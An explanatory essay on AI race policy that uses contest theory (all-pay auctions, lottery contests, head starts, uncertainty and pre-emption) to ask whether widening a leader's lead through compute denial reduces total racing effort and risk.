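# Widening a technology lead to reduce total racing effort

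## The proposal and the contest models behind it

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The main worry is that a developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to train its next system before it understands the last one. The obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together, and some of the racers say they would like that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of racing under a risk of disaster, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, and added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

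A different proposal, which does not need the agreement, is to widen the gap between the racers. Economists who study competition have long held that closely matched rivals compete harder than unequal ones. If the racer that is behind (the laggard) is held back until catching up looks hopeless, both sides may ease off, the laggard because trying gains it little and the racer in front (the leader) because no rival is close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found something like this in a formal model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close.

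In AI, the obvious way to widen a lead is through compute, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. The same chips are used to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so a racer short of chips can do less of all three. Compute denial means keeping a rival from the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs, chiefly through export controls, which are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that thinks the policy has gone much too far, the United States began restricting sales to China of AI chips and the technology for making them in October 2022, and later extended the limits to more countries, weaker chips and components such as high-bandwidth memory.

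### Contests

A contest is a competition in which every participant spends effort it cannot recover, whether or not it wins. Two firms racing for a patent are in a contest, but two families bidding for a house are not, because the family that loses keeps its money. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) gives the other half of the usual definition, which is that a participant's chance of success rises with what it spends relative to the others.

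Arms races and research races fit this description well, and Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists research and military conflict alongside lawsuits, elections and sport. A state that builds missiles to match its neighbour cannot get the money back when the neighbour builds more. A laboratory whose model comes second has still used the chips and months of work. AI fits less closely in that the runner-up usually has a product to sell, but the models still apply because a 60 percent chance of the whole prize can also represent 60 percent of a market.

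Contest theorists tend to use "effort" for anything a contestant puts in. A narrower definition is more useful for an AI race. Here, effort means the progress a racer buys, measured in units of performance, and spending means what that progress costs. The distinction makes no difference in many models, where a unit of effort costs a unit of money, but it matters once someone raises one side's prices, as compute denial does.

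How hard a racer tries also depends on its stake, which is how much better off it would be winning than losing. The stake is the prize plus any loser penalty, the harm a racer suffers from its rival's win beyond missing the prize. A firm that would gain a market worth 100 by winning, and be no worse off than today if it lost, has a stake of 100. A state that would gain 100 by winning, and be 50 worse off than today if its rival won, has a stake of 150.

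The theory relies mainly on two models. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins with certainty. If one laboratory puts in 30 units of effort and its rival puts in 29, the first takes the prize and the rival gets nothing for its effort, though two more units would have won. Either side could beat a predictable effort by slightly exceeding it, so in the model both choose their effort at random within a range.

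In a lottery contest, or Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so more effort improves a side's odds but never guarantees a win. If one side exerts 30 units of effort and its rival 29, their chances are about 51 and 49 percent. Two more units from the rival would only swap those chances.

Total effort depends heavily on the choice of model. Mealem and Nitzan give the standard totals in *Contest effort*. If two equal racers each have a stake of 100 and pay 1 per unit of effort, their total effort is 50 in the lottery contest and averages 100, the whole value of the prize, in the all-pay auction. They also note that the intensity of an all-pay auction depends largely on the gap between the contestants, while a lottery contest is less sensitive to it. So the proposal has most to offer if a slight lead in AI is decisive.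 In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, races in which a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory are also usually more dangerous. It is an open question whether AI is such a race or one in which luck and second chances count for a lot.

### Designers who want more effort

Most work on contest design assumes an organiser who wants the contestants to try hard. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as the convention in their field and follow it themselves. The assumption extends to research. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026), the organiser of a research prize may value both firms' effort, including the loser's, because even unsuccessful research can contribute to later innovation.

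Such a designer has a problem when the contestants are unequal. The weaker contestant has a poor chance of winning, so extra effort does little for it and it cuts back. The stronger one can then cut back too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The patent-race models of Grossman and Shapiro and of Harris and Vickers, which Chowdhury and colleagues review, contain a version that unfolds over time. In these models, the firm in front works harder than the firm behind, and both work harder as the gap shrinks.

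A designer who wants more effort from an uneven contest can favour the weaker side. Golf handicaps its best players, and racing officials put extra weight on favourite horses. A handicap makes each unit of a contestant's effort harder to produce or reduces how much it counts. A head start credits one side with a fixed amount of progress before the contest begins. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2016), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, cite real cases of both kinds: the University of Michigan once added 20 points, on a scale of 150, to the scores of minority applicants, and California gives small firms a 5 percent discount on their bids for highway work. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, report that when a designer can weight the efforts of two contestants who value the prize differently, the weight that yields the most effort exactly cancels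 the stronger side's advantage, so each side wins half the time.

### Turning the objective round

If effort is wasteful or dangerous, the same results imply the opposite policy. If levelling the field brings out the most effort, someone who wants less effort should tilt the field towards the side that is already stronger. Chowdhury and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they call the value of maximising effort "highly questionable" if the effort goes into corruption, harm or waste.

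Economists were studying wasteful contests, under the name rent seeking, long before anyone applied the models to AI. Rent seeking is spending to capture an advantage, such as a monopoly licence, that produces nothing for anybody else. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* credits Tullock with discovering the idea before any other modern economist, though he didn't call it rent seeking. Later writers, including Anne Krueger and Richard Posner, argued that with free entry the contestants would together spend the full value of the prize, so the waste would equal that value. Tullock thought this overstated the waste, since actual spending on lobbying often looks far smaller than what is at stake.

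Inequality between lobbyists is one explanation. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) analyzes a lottery contest between two lobbyists whose money is not equally effective. In this model, equal lobbyists together spend half the value of the prize. If one lobbyist's money is nine times as effective as the other's, their total spending falls to 18 percent of the prize, and it approaches zero as the gap widens further. The proposal for AI applies the same reasoning to racing effort, which, like lobbying expenditure, it aims to reduce.

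A few papers also study how to design the contest. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan (2010), in *Political Culture and Discrimination in Contests*, consider a designer who cares about public well-being as well as the contestants' efforts, and examine when the best bias favours the stronger contestant. In a related model that Mealem and Nitzan describe in *Contest effort*, a designer who gives enough weight to the contestants' welfare awards the prize to the side that values it more, without a contest. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (2024) also treats effort as a cost to society, and allows the designer to award prizes at random rather than by performance.

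These designers control the prize, which nobody does in an AI race. The closest equivalent is a government that can restrict the supply of chips, which lets it change a racer's cost of effort but little else. It is also likely to be the leader's own government, which wants its side to win and would favour denying rivals compute even if that did nothing to reduce total effort.

Contest theory gives further reason for caution. Cornes and Hartley show that inequality between contestants no longer reduces total effort when there are many contestants of each type, because the strong ones keep competing with one another. Slowing every Chinese laboratory, for example, would leave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as close together as before.

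The discouragement effect is also less well established than its reputation suggests. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue that it has no robust foundation in single-round contests. In their simple counterexample, the side with the highest sum of effort and luck wins, and a contestant's relative strength magnifies its own effort and shrinks its rival's. Total effort is 2 when the two are equal and 2.5 when one is twice as strong as the other. An earlier paper, *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016), showed that tilting a contest between equals can raise total effort, depending on how steeply the cost of extra effort rises.

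This counts against the claim that wider gaps mean less racing. It counts less against compute denial, which weakens one side without strengthening the other, because in the lottery contest total effort falls whenever either racer's costs rise, whatever happens to the gap.

### What a wide lead might do, and what might fall

People favour a wide lead for different reasons. One is that the laggard will give up or cut back because it no longer expects to win. Another is that the leader will relax because extra effort adds little to an already high chance of winning. Both predictions are about incentives and assume no goodwill, and together they make up the contest argument proper.

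They need not both come true. In a laboratory experiment by March and Sahm, which Chowdhury and colleagues review, inequality discouraged the weaker players but had no statistically significant effect on the stronger ones. In another experiment, by Fallucchi and colleagues, the stronger players tried about equally hard whether or not the match was even. If AI developers behave like these players, a wide lead would discourage the pursuer but leave the leader's pace much the same.

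Most policy advocates, Anthropic among them, argue instead that a leader with time to spare can use some of it for safety, even if the laggard is still racing at full effort. This depends on the leader choosing to use the time well, which no contest model guarantees. A leader that relaxes could just as easily move its chips from research to serving paying customers. Still, the extra time could be very valuable. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later, more capable system, so slower progress means reaching each level of capability better prepared.

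"Less racing" is also ambiguous. It can mean less spending, less effort or less risk of disaster, and the three can change by different amounts even in a toy example. In the lottery contest between two equal laboratories, each with a stake of 100 and a price of 1 per unit of progress, each spends 25 and buys 25 units. If the price doubles for one of them, making it the laggard, each side spends about 22 by Cornes and Hartley's formulas, so total spending drops from 50 to 44. The laggard's 22 now buys only 11 units, so total effort drops further, from 50 units to 33.

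Suppose instead that the laggard's price stays at 1 and the leader's is halved. The leader is again twice as efficient as its rival, and total spending again falls to 44, but total effort rises to 67. Someone who fears fast progress would therefore want the first policy and dread the second, even though the two look equally calming when measured by spending.

Risk is harder to infer than spending or effort. In the case where the laggard's price doubles, nearly all the lost progress is the laggard's, and the leader still buys 22 units, down from 25. Whether that reduces risk depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced technology matters, so a rival close behind adds no danger of its own. Under that assumption, a policy that stops the laggard but barely slows the leader has little effect on risk. Gan assumes that a catastrophe can start at any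 laboratory and ruins them all, so the danger falls somewhat when a laggard drops out. A fall in spending is therefore weak evidence that effort has fallen, and even a known fall in effort is weak evidence of lower risk.

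## How a wider gap lowers total effort

The contest argument for a wide lead uses two numbers for each racer. The stake, s, is what winning is worth to the racer, and the unit cost, c, is what it spends on one unit of progress. Dividing s by c gives the most effort the racer could rationally make, because beyond that point even a certain win would cost more than it was worth. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) calls this limit a contestant's reach. A laboratory with a stake of 100 and a unit cost of 1 has a reach of 100, and if its unit cost doubles, its reach falls to 50.

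Halving the laboratory's stake would also cut its reach to 50, and it would then choose the same efforts as if its costs had doubled. Economists usually state their results for contestants who value a prize differently. Their results about effort also apply to racers who pay different prices for it, but spending has to be calculated separately.

### If the highest effort wins

Suppose two laboratories compete in an all-pay auction with stakes of 100. Each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2, so their reaches, the most effort each can make without spending more than the stakes, are 100 and 50. Because a predictable effort is easy to beat, both choose their effort at random with fixed odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

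Neither racer makes more than 50 units of effort, because the laggard would lose money and the leader has no need to. The leader could guarantee itself a gain of about 50 by making slightly more than 50 units of effort and winning for certain. Siegel proves that the leader's expected gain equals that guaranteed amount and that the laggard's is zero.

A racer will choose at random only among effort levels with the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would pick the best one. For the laggard, one more unit of effort costs 2, so that unit must raise its chance of winning the stake of 100 by 2 percentage points. This happens only if the leader is equally likely to choose any effort from 0 to 50, which makes the leader's average effort 25.

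Each extra unit of effort reduces the leader's payoff by 1, so it must raise the leader's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. If the laggard spreads its effort over the same 50 units, that accounts for only 50 of the 100 points, so it must make no effort in half of races. In the other half, it chooses any level from 0 to 50 with equal probability. Its average effort is therefore 12.5, and expected total effort is 37.5, compared with 100 at parity, when both reaches are 100.

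The same steps work for any pair of reaches. Write R for the higher reach and r for the lower. The leader averages r/2. The laggard competes with probability r/R, and averages r/2 when it does. Adding the two gives:

expected total effort = (r/2)(1 + r/R)

*On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon, 2017) gives the same formula, with valuations in place of reaches. The leader's average effort depends only on the laggard's reach, and the leader's own strength affects only how often the laggard competes.

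In the example, the leader spends 25 (25 units at a price of 1) and so does the laggard (12.5 units at 2), for a total of 50. Whenever both racers have the same stake S, total spending is S times the leader's unit cost divided by the laggard's. Siegel gives a quicker way to get the same total, which is to subtract the racers' expected gains from the prize. At parity, they spend the full 100 and neither expects to gain anything. When the laggard's costs double, they spend 50 and the leader's expected gain is the remaining 50.

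### If effort only improves the odds

In a lottery contest the racers have no need to randomise, because slightly outdoing a rival never flips the result. Each racer adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit raises a racer's chance of winning by its rival's effort divided by the square of total effort. With equal stakes S and total effort X, the two racers therefore stop where:

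S × (laggard's effort) / X² = leader's unit cost

S × (leader's effort) / X² = laggard's unit cost

Adding the two lines gives S/X on the left and the sum of the unit costs on the right, so:

total effort = S / (leader's unit cost + laggard's unit cost)

With unit costs of 1 and 2, total effort is 33.3 units, as in the earlier example where the laggard's price doubled. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) gives the general formula for spending. If one side is k times as efficient as the other, each spends S × k/(k + 1)². The costs affect spending only through their ratio, so spending in that example was the same when the leader's price was halved instead.

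### Weakening the laggard or strengthening the leader

The table applies these formulas to four races. Both racers have a stake of 100 throughout, and both start with a unit cost of 1.

| Change from parity | All-pay auction: effort | All-pay auction: spending | Lottery contest: effort | Lottery contest: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Laggard's cost doubled | 37.5 | 50 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
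| Laggard's cost multiplied by five | 12 | 20 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| Leader's cost halved | 75 | 50 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

Raising the laggard's costs lowers total effort in both models, and raising them further would push it towards zero. The models differ most when the increase is small. A 10 percent increase reduces total effort by about 13 percent in the all-pay auction and by about 5 percent in the lottery contest.

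Lowering the leader's costs does far less to reduce total effort. In the all-pay auction, the leader still averages half the laggard's reach however low the leader's costs fall, so total effort never drops below 50. In the lottery contest, total effort rises towards 100 as the leader's cost approaches zero, because the leader exerts more effort when progress costs it less and the laggard cuts back only a little.

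"Widening the lead" therefore refers to two policies with different effects. Export controls that make a rival's computing power more expensive correspond to the second and third rows of the table, while subsidies for the leader's own data centres correspond to the fourth.

A government that wants to stay ahead may well both lower its own side's costs and raise its rival's. Suppose it cuts its own side's unit cost by a third and raises its rival's by a third. The leader is now twice as efficient as the laggard, but total effort in the lottery contest is still 50 because the two unit costs still add up to 2. In the all-pay auction, total effort falls to about 56, a much smaller reduction than the fall to 37.5 from doubling the laggard's unit cost alone.

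Drugov and Ryvkin explain that total effort in the lottery contest is always half the harmonic mean of the two reaches (an average that leans towards the smaller number), so a change that leaves the harmonic mean the same also leaves effort the same, however far apart the racers end up. They add that the usual story, in which the weaker side cuts back and the stronger side follows, fits only one widely used model, the lottery contest with totals counted in spending, and its close relatives.

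### How much of the fall comes from the gap

Raising the laggard's costs widens the gap, but it also makes progress more expensive, which would reduce effort even if the gap had no effect. Yoon separates the two effects for the all-pay auction, where total effort is the sum of the two valuations times their ratio (lower over higher), divided by two. Effort rises with the sum, which Yoon calls the absolute effect, and falls as the ratio becomes more unequal, which Yoon calls the relative effect.

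Reaches can stand in for valuations here. At parity they sum to 200 and their ratio is 1, which gives a total effort of 100. Doubling the laggard's costs leaves reaches of 100 and 50. To isolate the effect of the gap, we can first lower the ratio to one half while holding the sum at 200. The reaches are then 133 and 67, and effort falls to 50. Reducing the sum to its actual value of 150 lowers effort further, to 37.5. By this accounting, the gap explains 50 of the 62.5 units lost.

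Halving the leader's costs first causes the same drop in total effort, from 100 to 50. But the leader can now put in much more effort, so the sum grows to 300 and total effort rises back to 75.

The reduction divides very differently in the lottery contest. Lowering the ratio to one half while holding the sum at 200 reduces effort only from 50 to 44.4. With the ratio still at one half, effort falls to 33.3 if the sum shrinks to 150 and rises to 66.7 if it grows to 300. The gap accounts for only a third of the reduction from doubling the laggard's costs, and the rest comes from one racer's progress becoming more expensive.

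This matters when the alternative is to slow both racers, for example with a tax on computing power that doubles their costs. In the lottery contest, the tax would cut total effort to 25, a bigger reduction than doubling only the laggard's costs. In the all-pay auction, the tax would cut total effort to 50, but exempting the leader would cut it further, to 37.5. This is the strongest form of the contest argument, and it depends on a small lead being decisive.

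### A laboratory test

March and Sahm tested the lottery contest on 192 people, most of them students, at a laboratory in Munich. Pairs of players bought lottery tickets for a prize of 200 points in each of the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, in each of the last ten. In some sessions every point bought one ticket, while in the others one player in each pair got two tickets per point.

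In theory, the two-to-one advantage should cut both players' spending by 11 percent. With the large prize, once the players had gained some experience, the weaker ones spent 27 percent less than players in even matches and the stronger ones only 0.5 percent less. March and Sahm conclude that stressing the differences between contestants may reduce wasteful effort less than theory suggests. This is a fair warning about the stronger players, but judging by the paper's averages, a pair's combined spending fell by about 14 percent with the large prize, slightly more than the predicted 11 percent, because the weaker players cut back so much. With the small prize, it fell by about 7 percent.

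The experiment also bears on the difference between effort and spending. If tickets count as effort, the double tickets are a cut in the leader's costs. By that measure, pairs with the large prize produced 36 percent more effort than even pairs, close to the 33 percent predicted by theory. Only the relative number of tickets affects the odds, so the same data can also represent a laggard whose points buy half as many tickets. In that case effort fell by 32 percent, again close to the predicted 33. The lottery formulas therefore predicted total effort well, although they were wrong about which player would cut back.

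A twofold advantage is also fairly small. March and Sahm cite another experiment, by Rockenbach and Waligora, in which stronger players did not reduce their effort when their costs were half their opponents', but did when their costs were a quarter of their opponents'.

### Starting ahead

A racer can also lead by starting with a better model, even if each further unit of progress costs it as much as it costs its rival. This is a head start, and it works differently from a handicap.

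Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, solves the all-pay auction for this case. If winning is worth 100 to each racer, each unit of effort costs 1, and the leader has a head start of 50, the laggard must make 50 units of effort before it has any chance, and would never make more than 100. The laggard stays out half the time. Independently, the leader adds nothing half the time and relies on its head start. Otherwise, each aims for a final level between 50 and 100, with every level equally likely, which takes an average of 25 units of effort from the leader and 75 from the laggard. Averaged over all races, the leader supplies 12.5 units and the laggard 37.5.

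Total effort is 50, the stake S minus the head start h. With a unit cost of 1, total effort and total spending both equal S minus h for any head start up to S, so each extra unit of lead reduces total effort by one unit. If the laggard can copy part of the leader's work before the race starts, total effort rises by as much as the lead shrinks.

Which side supplies most of the remaining effort depends on the kind of lead. After a doubling of the laggard's costs, the leader supplies 25 of the 37.5 units. After a head start of 50, the laggard supplies three quarters of the total. Siegel finds the same difference with any number of prizes. Contestants with higher valuations spend more than their rivals, but contestants with larger head starts spend less.

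A small lead barely reduces the laggard's average effort. With a lead of 10, the leader's average effort falls from 50 to 40.5, while the laggard's falls only to 49.5. The laggard competes a little less often, but when it does, it exerts more effort because it has to overcome the lead.

The imbalance is greater in the lottery contest. Franke and colleagues show that a contestant with a head start reduces its effort by one unit for each unit of head start, until its effort reaches zero. Two equal racers with stakes of 100 would each make 25 units of effort. If one gets a head start of 25, it stops making any effort, while the other still makes 25 units. With a head start of 50, the leader still makes no effort and the laggard's effort falls to about 21.

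A large enough head start ends the race. If it reaches 100 in these examples, overtaking would cost the laggard more than winning is worth, so neither side makes any effort. A difference in costs never reduces effort to zero. Siegel notes that in an all-pay auction no difference in valuations, however large, keeps the weaker side out for good. Even if the laggard's costs rose a hundredfold, total effort would still be about half a unit.

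A handicap and a head start reinforce each other when they favour the same side. A head start ends the race once it matches the most effort the laggard is willing to make, so a lead of 50 is enough if the laggard's costs have doubled. Combinations too small to end the race still reduce effort. In the all-pay auction, a head start of 25 alone cuts total effort from 100 to 75, and doubled costs alone cut it to 37.5. Together they cut it to about 16.

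A head start and a cost advantage cancel out when they favour opposite sides. Suppose one racer starts 50 ahead and its costs then double. Total effort rises from 50 to 87.5, because the rival's lower costs make up for starting behind and the race is close again. Li and Yu worked out this arrangement, which Franke and colleagues report as the best head start for a designer who wants to maximise effort. In this model, chip controls on a rival that had already pulled ahead would speed the race up.

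Total effort can also be a poor guide to how far the best racer gets. In *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*, Seel and Wasser (2014) study equal rivals who each know only their own valuation of the prize. They find that any head start lowers total effort, but a moderate one raises the expected highest effort.

### What the calculation assumes

Apart from that last result, everything so far assumes two racers who know each other's stakes and costs exactly. A third racer close to the leader would give the leader another rival to compete with. Uncertainty about a rival's strength would weaken the argument particularly when the gap is small. Yoon finds that when valuations are private, the relative effect is zero at exact parity and turns negative only once the racers are unequal.

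The model also has just one round, in which each racer chooses its effort without seeing the other's choice. Neither can respond by building a cheaper source of chips or winning back lost ground. The model assumes that every unit of effort costs the same as the one before, which is unlikely to be true of a laboratory running short of computing power.

The prize is fixed at 100 whether the winner is barely ahead or far in front, and whether it arrives early or late. The loser forgoes the prize but suffers no further penalty; such a penalty would extend its reach. In these models, racers can spend money only on their own progress and not on slowing the leader down, so a laggard that can no longer afford to catch up can only stop.

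## When rivals are uncertain or the lead can be fought over

The totals so far hold for two racers who know each other's strength exactly and start with a gap that neither chose. AI developers have to guess how strong their rivals are, and they compete to get ahead in the first place. Uncertainty about rivals weakens the case for widening a lead mainly when the lead is small, but competition for the lead can weaken it whatever the lead's size.

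### Guessing at a rival's strength

Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studied an all-pay auction in which each contestant knows its own value for the prize but only the probabilities of its rival's possible values. Each contestant's value can be anything from zero up to some maximum, and a contestant becomes stronger when its maximum rises. When one of two equal contestants becomes slightly stronger, total spending would fall if valuations were public, because the weaker contestant would compete less often. With private valuations, both contestants spend more on average, and total spending rises by exactly half as much as it would if both had become stronger. This holds however little private information there is, as long as every value in the range remains possible.

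This happens because private information lets some contestants respond to a stronger rival. When valuations are public, equal contestants expect to gain nothing, so neither has any expected profit to give up if its rival gets stronger. When valuations are private, a contestant that values the prize highly expects a profit, since its rival probably values it less. If the rival now bids higher at the top of its range, this contestant can bid slightly higher still without expecting a loss. Contestants with low valuations may well give up sooner, as in the usual account, but near parity the extra effort from those with high valuations outweighs that.

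Compute denial weakens one racer instead of strengthening the other, so this result does not directly apply. Kirkegaard also finds that a small handicap between two equals barely changes total spending if the prize's value to each stays the same. Raising one racer's costs is such a handicap. When rivals are uncertain of each other's strength, a 1 percent increase therefore leaves total spending about the same and lowers total effort by about half a percent, because that racer gets less for its money. The gap itself does not reduce effort further. When strengths are public, the same increase lowers total effort by about 1.5 percent.

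Larger gaps have larger effects. Suppose each racer's reach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only that racer knows it. By Kirkegaard's formulas, total effort averages 33 when the racers are evenly matched. Doubling the laggard's costs lowers the average to 22, a fall of 35 percent, compared with a fall of 62.5 percent when both reaches are public. Halving the leader's costs instead raises the average to 43, whereas the same change lowers total effort by a quarter when both reaches are public.

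These changes are close to those in the lottery contest, where total effort falls or rises by a third. Private information has much the same effect as luck here, and it removes most of the sensitivity to small gaps that made the all-pay auction so favourable to the proposal. In Kirkegaard's version of this example, making the leader stronger lowers total spending only once the leader is already about 12 times as strong as the laggard. If the racers know each other's strength almost exactly, a very wide gap still lowers total spending, because equal rivals spend nearly the whole prize and extremely unequal ones spend about half of it.

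A racer can also be unsure how far ahead its rival is. Seel (2013), in *The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, analysed a contest in which the leader knows the size of its head start but the laggard knows only how likely each size is. If winning is worth 100 units of effort and the leader makes no effort, the laggard gains on average from making 40 units only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the head start is below 40. The laggard competes exactly as if there were no head start if it would gain against an idle leader at every level of effort up to 100, and neither side makes any effort if the laggard would lose at every level.

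Total effort can drop abruptly when the range of possible head starts widens. If the head start is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, total effort averages 55. If the range is 0 to 110, total effort is zero. Under the narrower range, a laggard that is 80 behind makes 50 units of effort on average, compared with 18 if it knew the gap. Under the wider range, a laggard that is 5 behind gives up a race it could easily have contested.

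### What happens when rivals find out

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race for a dangerous military technology focuses on what the rivals know. Each of two states has a research capability, determined by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The better performer is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", the loss a state suffers from its rival coming first.

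In the model's three information conditions, each state knows neither capability, only its own, or both. A state that doesn't know even its own capability is cautious because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, and this condition is never more dangerous than the one in which each state knows only its own. Making both capabilities public can increase or reduce the danger, since it calms states that turn out to be far apart in capability and alarms those that turn out to be close.

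In a fully decisive race, the leader's safety level falls steeply as the capability gap narrows. It equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the leader fully safe, but a gap of 0.09 cuts its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster if it wins. In both cases, the laggard's safety level is a tenth of the leader's. A wide gap is safe because the laggard could win only by taking a gamble that is worse for it than losing, so the leader can stop cutting corners on safety.

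Averaged over all possible gaps, publicity makes the race safer when luck matters a good deal and more dangerous when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 in performance (capability runs from 0 to 1.44) has about a 65 percent chance of winning. Their states have fixed budgets, so the model measures how far states cut corners, not their total effort.

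They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted of an arsenal it did not have. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

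The missile case fits the theory poorly, because the United States thought it was far behind and raced harder instead of being discouraged. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to secrecy and suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved their claims. But a government unwilling to accept losing might have built the missiles anyway.

The race for the atomic bomb is a better example of a lead that did not reduce racing because nobody could see it. The Americans did not know that Germany's project was making little progress. Einstein later wrote that, had he known, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Knowing about the lead might still not have been enough to slow the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

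A lead therefore has to be visible as well as large, or at least the laggard has to believe in it. It may be better to hide a narrow lead. AI developers hide a lot about where they stand. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an outside evaluator with access to internal data, appeared without most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This protects a lead but also conceals it. A company could protect its lead without concealing it by revealing how good its best model is but not how it trained it.

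Some developers have begun to disclose their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Emery-Xu and colleagues find disclosure most dangerous between close rivals in a decisive race. However, their model does not allow for agreements, and both companies published these figures to help developers agree on common limits.

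### Pre-emption and leapfrogging

When racers can watch and respond to each other over time, even a tiny lead can be decisive. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery on any given day depends on how long it has been working. One firm alone would profit, but two firms that both stayed to the end would lose money.

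The firm that started first is also the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever its rival does. After that it will never quit, so the rival will have to. Both firms foresee this, so the rival drops out at once, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. Economists call this pre-emption.

Widening the lead reduces total racing effort only if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways a laggard might leapfrog the leader. If the research has stages, a lucky laggard may complete the first stage before the leader does. Or the leader may learn what the laggard has done only after a delay, which gives the laggard time to catch up unseen.

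In their example of a delay, a firm can advance one step per period or pay more than twice as much to advance two. Firms that are level near the finish both advance two steps. A firm that is one step behind sometimes advances two steps and sometimes quits. A firm that is two steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step. Total effort drops from four steps per period to one, but the most advanced firm slows only by half. When the delay is shorter, a smaller lead is enough to make the laggard quit.

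Close monitoring makes a small lead enough to deter racing in this model, but makes it dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The models differ in whether the leader can respond to a sprint in time. It can in a patent race with good monitoring, so sprinting is pointless, but in a race with a single decision, a laggard that cuts corners may get ahead before the leader can respond. AI developers usually train models in private and reveal them at release, so a laggard can sprint unseen for months. This makes leapfrogging easier, so only a lead of several steps is likely to discourage rivals.

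*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) model patent races that also support the idea that a wider gap reduces racing, though it does so gradually. In both models, the leader accounts for most of the remaining effort.

How much a leader slows down once its lead is safe depends on how fast it would go alone. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which uses an earlier model without technological uncertainty, shows that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any influence the rival does have ends after the opening stage. A company that wants a better model for its own customers could keep up a fast pace even without a rival behind it.

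### Fighting for the lead

Fudenberg and colleagues find that when the two firms in the step-by-step race start level and far from the finish, both research intensely until only one is left. The race then calms down, but the firms have already spent, on average, as much as the survivor will later earn in profit.

The same thing happens in a two-stage all-pay auction. Two equal racers, each with a stake S and a unit cost of 1, first compete for an advantage that multiplies the loser's unit cost by k, and then race for the prize. They spend a total of S/k in the second stage. The leader's expected gain from that stage is the remainder, S(1 − 1/k), and the laggard's is zero.

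The advantage is therefore worth S(1 − 1/k) to whichever racer gets it. Equal racers in an all-pay auction together spend the full value of what they are competing for, so the first stage costs them S(1 − 1/k). Adding the two stages gives:

S(1 − 1/k) + S/k = S

Total spending equals the stake S, whatever the size of the advantage k. With a stake of 100 and k = 2, the racers spend 50 on getting the advantage and 50 on the race that follows. With k = 5, they spend 80 and 20. A bigger advantage reduces spending in the second stage but raises it in the first by the same amount. The same is true of a head start h, which is worth h to the leader and reduces later spending by h.

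Total effort falls a little because the laggard's spending is less effective in the second stage. If the first stage is itself a research race, total effort is 87.5 with k = 2, compared with 100 in a single race between equals. No other value of k reduces it further.

In the lottery contest, competing for the advantage raises total spending without reducing total effort. With k = 2, racers spend about 17 in the first stage and 44 in the second, or 61 altogether, while equal racers in a single contest would spend 50. Total effort over the two stages is exactly 50 for every k.

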